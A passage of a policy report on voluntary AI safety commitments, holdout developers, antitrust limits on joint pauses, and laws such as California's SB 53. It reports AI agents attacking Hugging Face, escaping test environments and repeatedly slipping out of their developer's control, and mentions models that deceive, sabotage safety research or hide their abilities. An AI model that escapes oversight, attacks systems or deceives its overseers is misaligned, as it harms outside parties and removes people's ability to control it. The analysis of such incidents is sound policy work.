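In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed what successful programmes have in common. Campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, someone impartial checks whether they comply, and members have a forum for changing the rules as the programme grows.

The American nuclear industry is the usual success story. King and Lenox cite research crediting its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Chile has also had some success with agreements that included clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties, backed by a fairly strong regulator.

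Outside checks are not enough by themselves. Under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, a third party can certify a facility. Coglianese and Nash report that, in one of the most sophisticated studies, certified facilities were in violation of the law for only one week less on average than other facilities.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when mandatory rules are a real possibility. This makes it harder to credit the programmes themselves. A company that expected a law against one of the 33/50 chemicals had good reason to start cutting early whether or not it joined. The threat of a law may have caused most of the cuts, with the programme providing a convenient way to respond.

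AI advocates can reasonably expect a promise to change little if the company sets its own target, assesses its own compliance and faces no penalty. The Seoul commitments fit that description fairly closely. Evaluators who can publish their findings are a clear improvement, but the nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and its members competed less fiercely than AI companies do.

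AI companies' own progress reports also deserve some suspicion. Coglianese and Nash describe a US government registry in which participants chose which greenhouse gas reductions to report, and reported reductions while their emissions rose.

The typical 5% does not carry over to AI, because a percentage of emissions is very different from a percentage of catastrophic risk. The statistical methods don't carry over well either. Suppose that three of five frontier developers sign a pledge, and all three then improve more than the other two. If signing made no difference and luck decided the order, the signers would still take the top three places one time in ten. With so few companies, evaluators will have to rely mainly on timing, documents and testimony. But advocates need to persuade only a handful of companies, whereas the EPA had to recruit thousands.

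### A six-factor estimate

An estimate of a whole campaign needs more than additionality. The proportional reduction in risk is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = c \times f \times a \times s \times r \times t$$

where $R$ is the risk without the campaign. All the values below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Rise in the chance of a commitment due to the campaign | 0.3 |
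| $f$ | Follow-through on the commitment | 0.5 |
| $a$ | Additionality of what the companies then do | 0.4 |
| $s$ | Share of frontier development that the commitment covers | 0.5 |
| $r$ | Reduction in risk where companies apply the safeguard | 0.1 |
| $t$ | Share of the relevant period for which it lasts | 0.5 |

Multiplying them gives 0.0015, a 0.15% cut in risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe over the whole period were 10%, another invented number, the campaign would reduce it to 9.985%. About 6,700 such campaigns would prevent one catastrophe on average. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could kill everyone might still consider such a campaign good value.

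Advocates can easily confuse $c$ with $a$. The value of $c$ is lower if the company would have signed without the campaign, and $a$ is lower if it would have acted without signing. An advocate who asks only "would it have happened anyway?" will probably make one deduction when two are needed.

Together, the invented values of $f$, $a$ and $r$ imply that a commitment reduces the risk from a signatory by 2% while it lasts. That is within the 0–10% range that Morgenstern and Pizer found for energy programmes, so the values may be less pessimistic than they look, though the comparison is loose.

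Changing only additionality and the reduction in risk gives very different results:

| | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.1$ | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| $a = 0.4$ | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| $a = 0.8$ | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The highest result is 240 times the lowest, and an informed person could defend any of these values for some AI commitment. The estimate is therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. In Šimčikas's estimate for eggs, most of the uncertainty came from how long the change would otherwise have taken. For AI, most of it probably comes from $r$, since nobody has measured how much any safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

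### Where the multiplication misleads

Asking for a stronger safeguard changes several factors in the formula at once. If $r$ rose to 0.5 and the other factors stayed the same, the result would rise to 0.75%. But companies refuse strong asks more often and are more likely to break the commitments they make. Suppose $c$ falls to 0.03 and $f$ to 0.25. Additionality might rise to 0.9, because few companies would do anything so burdensome unasked. The result is then about 0.08%, roughly half of what the modest ask achieves.

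Multiplying averages can also mislead when companies differ. Suppose a campaign targets two equally large developers. It raises the chance that the careful one signs by 0.5, but its additionality is only 0.1, because that company would have done most of the work anyway. For the careless one, the figures are 0.1 and 0.7. The averages are 0.3 and 0.4, as in the example above, and their product is 0.12. The correct figure is 0.06, the average of the two companies' separate products, 0.05 and 0.07. Accounting for the tendency of careful companies to sign first therefore halves the estimate, from 0.15% to 0.075%.

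The share of time covered is also misleading if the risk is not spread evenly. A promise that a company keeps for the first half of a ten-year period and then drops has $t = 0.5$ by the calendar. If nine-tenths of the danger comes in the second half, the right value is 0.1. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment about two and a half years after making it, when its leaders could see much more dangerous models coming.

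The effect on law may be the largest omission. Suppose a law would cut the risk by 15%, and a commitment raises the chance of that law by one percentage point. This gives an expected risk reduction of 0.15%, as much as the whole direct effect in the example. If the commitment instead makes the law one percentage point less likely, because politicians think the companies have dealt with the problem, it cancels the direct effect. Advocates who leave this out could mistake a harmful commitment for a helpful one.

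### Testing before release

Pre-release testing under the 2023 White House commitments is a good case for trying out the tests, because companies clearly do it. They promised that both staff and outsiders would red-team new models before release. Wang and colleagues list the risks this testing was meant to cover, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, control of autonomous systems, harm to society and wider national security concerns.

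A before-and-after comparison is discouraging. The law firm Slaughter and May said of the July 2023 announcement that the companies would already be testing their models before release, and that the text didn't detail what the tests would look like or who would do them. If that is right, the commitment didn't cause the companies to start testing, although it may have made the tests broader or brought in more outsiders. But a law firm's remark is fairly weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much testing each company did.

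Comparing signers with non-signers helps little. Most of the big American developers signed, and xAI was the main exception, so nobody could separate the effect of the pledge from the other ways xAI differs from its rivals.

Timing gives slightly more information. Ten months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, outside evaluators had little publicly known access to unreleased models. The text did not say how much access they should get, so the companies could have been keeping their word. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, but by then they had also written their own safety frameworks and made promises at two summits, and any of these could have led to the agreement.

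Company documents also show little sign that the commitment made testing much broader. By the end of 2024, only two of the 16 signatories had published evidence of testing for every risk on the list. As for testimony, Karnofsky credits Anthropic's own policy for the company's jailbreak defences.

On this evidence, a reasonable guess for additionality is 0.1 or 0.2, well below the 0.4 in the worked example. The test plans that companies had made by June 2023 for unreleased models could overturn that guess. If a company's plan left out biological weapons in June but included them in August, and emails showed staff citing the White House promise as the reason, the commitment would deserve much more credit.

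### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

After a campaign, its supporters can nearly always find something that improved. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would show that the ask had failed. These criteria have to concern steps earlier than a catastrophe, because the absence of one can't show whether the commitment worked. If a commitment reduced the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9985%, detecting the difference would take hundreds of millions of years of observation.

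The evaluators' letter of September 2026 is recent enough for advocates to do this properly. The thresholds below are illustrative, and advocates would check them on 18 September 2027, a year after the letter.

| Step | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| The ask | Evaluators with full access say they learned nothing important that tests of the finished model would have missed |
| Commitment | Fewer than three frontier developers have signed terms that include employee-level access and a right to publish |
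| Follow-through | At half or more of the companies that signed, evaluators report that the company withheld promised access or blocked a finding |
| Additionality | Signers give evaluators no more than METR already had in its work with companies before the letter, or non-signers have opened up just as much |
| Lower risk | Evaluators report a serious problem, and the company changes no training run, safeguard or release because of it |

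If evaluators find no serious problem in the first year, advocates should leave the last row undecided, since that result could mean either that the models are safe or that the tests are weak. A company that keeps its terms secret should count as not having signed, because otherwise the most secretive developers would be the hardest to mark down.

Advocates also need to decide which companies to count, since that choice can change the result as much as it did for the egg pledges. For the evaluators' letter, the fair choice is to count every frontier developer, because the signatories addressed all of them.

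Someone outside the campaign should judge the results, ideally a person whose job doesn't depend on the answer. Funders should also say beforehand how they will respond to each kind of failure. If companies refuse to commit, a different request or more pressure may make sense. If companies commit and keep their word but would have done the same anyway, funders should stop paying for the campaign, even though the promises were kept.

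## When some developers make no commitment

A company can keep a commitment and change its behavior as a result without making the world much safer, because a rival may carry on without safeguards. A holdout is a developer that makes no commitment, or abandons one, while others keep theirs.

Each company that gave up caged eggs helped some hens, whatever its competitors did. One sceptic, responding to Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours, argued that AI advocates might gain almost nothing until they have permanently persuaded every frontier developer. The sceptic's reason was that a company that drops its safeguards for only a few months could undo everyone else's precautions. The sceptic accepted that covering, for example, 60% of development during the most dangerous period might still help a lot. But if nobody can recapture a dangerous AI once it escapes, one short lapse is enough to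 undo those precautions.

### Karnofsky's case for partial adoption

Rob Wiblin had raised a similar worry in the 80,000 Hours interview, suggesting that the most reckless company might determine the outcome and that a terrorist refused by one model could try another. Karnofsky replied that much of this would be true if Anthropic alone had good safeguards. He hopes that other companies will copy them once they are cheap, so that all the leading developers have at least moderate protection.

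He then expects the better-behaved AIs to provide some of the protection. They would be running most of the economy and could detect and obstruct dangerous AIs. He says police keep order reasonably well even though criminals ignore rules that the police have to follow. He thinks the careful side will probably win if it has 70% or 90% of the resources. Bioweapons could be an exception, though he considers that theoretical so far. He also admits that the careless companies have to be behind, and that if they aren't, "we do have a problem".

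Karnofsky doubts that careful companies could get all the others to hold back by setting an example. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because people who want to win would take the investment and much of the talent.

### Five developers

Suppose that four developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance, all independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

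$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^4 \times (1 - 0.10) \approx 17.0\%$$

If the four careful developers halve their risk, the total risk falls to about 13.5%. It cannot fall below 10% unless the fifth developer also reduces its risk.

| Case | Each of the four | The fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a commitment | 2% | 10% | 17.0% |
| The four halve their risk | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| The four remove their risk entirely | 0% | 10% | 10.0% |
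| Only the fifth halves its risk | 2% | 5% | 12.4% |
| The four halve their risk and help to contain the fifth | 1% | 6% | 9.7% |
| The four halve their risk but the fifth gets ahead | 1% | 14% | 17.4% |

With these invented numbers, the four developers' commitments remove about a fifth of the total risk, which is well worth having. But persuading the developer that made none to halve its risk would reduce the total by more than all four commitments combined.

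Some of the assumptions favour Karnofsky. If the fifth developer had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same effort by the other four would reduce the total only from 53.9% to 52.0%. Assuming that the companies fail independently also favours him. If they shared a flawed training method, and the careful ones failed only in situations where the careless one failed too, the total would be 10% whether or not the four improved.

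The model holds the fifth developer's risk fixed, which is unfair to Karnofsky, since he expects well-behaved AIs to help contain badly behaved ones. If the well-behaved AIs cut the fifth developer's risk to 6%, the total falls below the supposed minimum of 10%. But the fifth developer's risk could also rise, because safeguards slow its competitors or because dangerous users move to its model. An increase from 10% to about 13.6% would cancel the whole benefit.

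The argument therefore depends largely on how close the holdout is to the frontier. Karnofsky's reply is fairly convincing if the careless company is two years behind, but much weaker if the gap is a few months, which is normal among the leading American companies.

### Clauses about rivals

Some companies' policies allow for competitors with weaker safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of a responsible scaling policy, that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would acknowledge any such change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception from October 2024 until its rewrite in February 2026.

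Such clauses keep a careful company from falling behind its competitors without making AI safer, but they can also make a holdout more harmful. In the model, if the fifth developer's release leads each of the other four to let its risk rise from 1% back to 2%, the total risk returns to 17.0%, although the fifth developer is no more dangerous than before.

Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite as a change of starting point. The company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead. A company unsure about its rivals would therefore keep the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the stronger ones.

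Anthropic also has a clause that works in the other direction. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them if it can do so at comparable cost. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition and want other companies to copy it. But the clause can work only where companies can see what their rivals are doing, and they reveal least about security. The cost condition also excuses Anthropic from matching a rival that accepts a much heavier burden.

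In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger conditional offer. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, calls this a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That may be too cynical, but any one of those developers can release Anthropic from the promise by refusing to slow down.

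### What the incidents caused

Companies slowed down on their own in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until late that month. Anthropic, which had found similar but less severe incidents of its own, halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI's agents escaped from another test environment, and the company paused training again.

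Each company paused to fix its own problems, without waiting for its rivals to stop or trying to match the other. A company gives up less by pausing after an incident, because it has to repair its systems anyway and a second accident would be far more embarrassing than a delay. Existing safety policies may have made the decisions easier, but the incidents are enough to explain them. By comparison, when the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause for six months in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed its letter but, as Felstead notes, no company stopped.

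The attack also influenced Anthropic, which hadn't caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. In the same essay, on 12 September, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

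### What companies matched

Altman's response that day is the clearest case of matching in 2026. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within hours but took much longer to act. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's step as a promise. OpenAI signed agreements with its assessors 65 days after Altman's post, whereas Anthropic took 33 days to give METR access, and OpenAI's terms were weaker.

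Even at Anthropic, most evaluators get less than the original promise suggested. Reuters describes two tiers below METR's: a middle tier whose evaluators can publish without approval but have less access than METR, and a lowest tier whose evaluators carry out only narrow investigations. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in December that the commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks even a well-meaning company finds full access expensive and annoying because it has intellectual property to protect.

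Still, the commitments probably contributed more to this access than any incident did. An accident gives a company a reason to repair its systems, but not to issue company laptops to six outsiders and let them publish what they find.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers an explanation of why rivals copy such practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "race to the top" and says it works best if the company setting the example is in the lead.

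Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a practice, which could mislead the company's rivals. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to be responsible. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is probably weakest at a holdout that doesn't mind losing safety-minded recruits.

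In September, Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei. These responses bear on Karnofsky's 2025 claim that many developers don't want to slow down. Either more leaders wanted to slow down than he thought, or they changed their minds over the summer. But Mark Zuckerberg had disagreed with the employees' statement in July, and agreeing with an essay commits a company to little.

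### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start main training for its next model in January instead of November. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

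Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, though its smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. A six-week delay is a significant step to take alone, because a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead.

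Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's documents show when training was due to start, and that the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that two new Claude models had come out on 9 November, so the delay hadn't stopped Anthropic from launching products.

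The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, two weeks before it declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so the declaration didn't trigger the delay. Amodei's September essay publicly calling for slower progress may have contributed, since continuing at full speed would have looked hypocritical. But the same worries could have led to both the essay and the delay.

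Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities before using that model in research aimed at building more capable successors. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Amodei wants a law that would initially make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as his own company is trying alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

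A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with their own statement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. That proposal doesn't match Anthropic's delay or waiting period, which both affect what a company does now.

### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

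Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a classic example, and that a joint pause closely resembles one. A company that pauses by itself makes no agreement and runs little risk under this section.

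He applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, and the others would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
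| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High, with a possibility of automatic illegality |

Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause more reliable. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

The companies couldn't count on safety as a defence. An engineers' association once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the court rejected the argument. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Felstead argues that fear of litigation may also deter milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing and sharing information.

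The safest approach for advocates is to ask each company to adopt a safeguard regardless of what its rivals do. For very burdensome measures, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a company promise to adopt them once it has assurance that every other frontier developer will too. This is harder to do legally, because the assurance could start to look like an agreement between the companies.

### The lawsuit and the accord

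On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite the leaders' public responses on 12 September and the employees' statement in July.

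The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to hold back. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If a court treated public agreement with a competitor's essay as joining a conspiracy, the race to the top would become legally dangerous. But the promise Altman matched was about access for evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output, and Anthropic decided by itself to delay training.

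Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver for certain conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The White House Accord of 29 September partly fulfills this request, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Their lawyers may be more comfortable with talks about audits and controls when the government convenes them.

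The accord probably does much less for a joint pause. Felstead says the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at specified thresholds, but the accord isn't legally binding. An earlier Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise, in published guidance, to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help, though state attorneys general could still sue.

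The accord also includes Meta and SpaceXAI, two of the American developers more likely to refuse, but no Chinese developer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Mathur estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American pause would erase that lead within about a year if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

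## Commitments as a path to law, or a substitute for it

A law could bind every developer at once, without rivals having to agree. Many supporters of voluntary commitments wanted such a law from the start. When the first companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety wrote in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* that it hoped the commitments would "set the stage for binding" rules. Ten months later, after the Seoul summit, it headlined its newsletter with a warning that voluntary commitments were insufficient.

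### Why lawmakers copy companies

One of Karnofsky's original goals for responsible scaling policies was to try out safeguards that laws might later require. He hoped that politicians would treat company practice as the minimum if they became keen to act, and thought it might be the best anyone could get if they didn't. He says the officials he has dealt with care enormously about which safeguards are feasible without slowing the industry down, and a company that already uses a safeguard has shown it is feasible.

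Existing practice can also reduce opposition to a law. If three of five developers already use a safeguard, a law requiring it would change little for those three and would remove the advantage the other two get from skipping it.

Events in California fit this argument fairly well. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, and set up a working group to study the problem. A year later California enacted SB 53, the first American law regulating frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). SB 53 relies mainly on safety frameworks, which companies were already writing. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks and call them a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European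 Union.

This is not a clean test, because the working group's advice came between the two bills. Brittney Gallagher, in a critique written from The Midas Project's side, notes that Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Companies may have accepted the second bill because it required less. Karnofsky himself says that the new laws largely require companies to have a policy, and lawmakers haven't come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

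### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table shows the main ones, as enacted.

| Duty | What the company must do | What remains up to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Follow through | Keep to its published framework | How strict the framework is |
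| Be honest | Avoid misleading statements about its compliance | How much detail to volunteer |
| Report | Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal models, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Its own estimate of the risk |
| Explain changes | Publish any major revision, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether the revision strengthens or weakens the framework |

A catastrophic risk means, roughly, an incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

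Gallagher thinks this is far too little to deter companies of this size. When she wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If a company could gain $50 million by releasing a model early in breach of its framework, with a 20% chance of one maximum fine, the expected fine would be only $200,000. Publicity and a long investigation are probably bigger deterrents than the fine.

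California also has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still sued OpenAI, though not until November.

### New York, Europe and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025. The state's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explains, and Kathy Hochul used this power to bring the act much closer to California's SB 53. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California normally requires. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million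 in the bill legislators passed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. California's milder law made New York's easier to finish, but it probably also gave companies a model they could ask New York to follow.

The European Union legislated first, adopting a binding AI Act in 2024 and then publishing a code of practice (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*) that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must still obey the act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

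Illinois adds audits, which address Gallagher's criticism that the other laws lack independent checking. But an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will probably find that it complied.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's evaluations of hacking ability. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be certain that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, but was treating the model as if it had, as a precaution.

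Within days, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the new law. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards in case the model itself acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

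OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

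That timing weakens OpenAI's answer, because outsiders could not challenge the clarification before the release. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason for safeguards, but didn't do the same with uncertainty about autonomy. OpenAI has a partial defense, because the model had passed the hacking thresholds but, by the company's account, had not shown autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

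Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who now helps lead Guidelight, agreed. All three advocate stronger AI safety measures, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a court's ruling would be.

No official outcome is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The attack doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law in February, or that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the agents.

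The Midas Project made further allegations in September. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, under which it would rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports the group's claim that OpenAI had published no such ratings for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how those practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

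Before SB 53, a company in such a dispute risked little except its reputation. Now the attorney general can investigate and a judge can decide what the framework means. But this gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. Johnston thinks SB 53 already demands very little, because a company can choose and change its own plan, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

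### When a safety claim is deceptive

Consumer law can apply to a commitment even if no AI law covers it. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices.

A broken promise isn't automatically deceptive. If a company says it monitors all its agents but monitors only half, the statement is false when the company makes it. If the company promises to monitor them all by next year and fails, a regulator would usually need more to show deception, such as evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise or later claimed to have kept it. A claim to "take safety seriously" is usually too vague to prove false.

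Johnston had no examples when he suggested that abandoning a safety commitment might lead to a deception claim. California has since brought a related case. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's investigation.

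The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though a court could count far fewer violations.

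OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI could also argue that few customers chose ChatGPT because of how it ran internal tests. No court has ruled on the claims.

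If California wins, companies will have a stronger reason to ensure their safety claims are true, but also a reason to make fewer claims, which would hurt advocates who rely on public promises.

### The case that commitments replace law

Critics argue that commitments give politicians and companies an excuse to delay legislation. A government that has announced a pledge can say it has acted, and companies can ask legislators to wait and see how it works. The White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues, but more than three years later Congress was still debating what those regulations should be.

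The federal government has also tried to remove state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 260 state legislators from both parties wrote to oppose it. In March 2026 the White House again recommended overriding state laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendation included no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards to replace them. If Congress had agreed, developers might have had little to follow except their own promises.

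Critics also think companies will weaken any commitment that becomes expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard responsible scaling policies once those policies became inconvenient. They argued that even a company that starts out caring about safety needs investors and computing suppliers, who won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Less than two years later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

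A company can weaken its commitments before they become legally binding. Anthropic could have used its scaling policy to comply with SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without breaking its legal framework. Anthropic had some reason to separate the two documents, since a company that risks a fine for missing an ambitious goal will set easier goals, but that incentive is largely what the critics are pointing to.

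OpenAI's second framework is a less clear example, because it has a category for loss of control, which the company's older framework lacks. A company that writes a separate document for regulators doesn't always promise less in it.

Companies can also avoid a commitment by interpreting it narrowly. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

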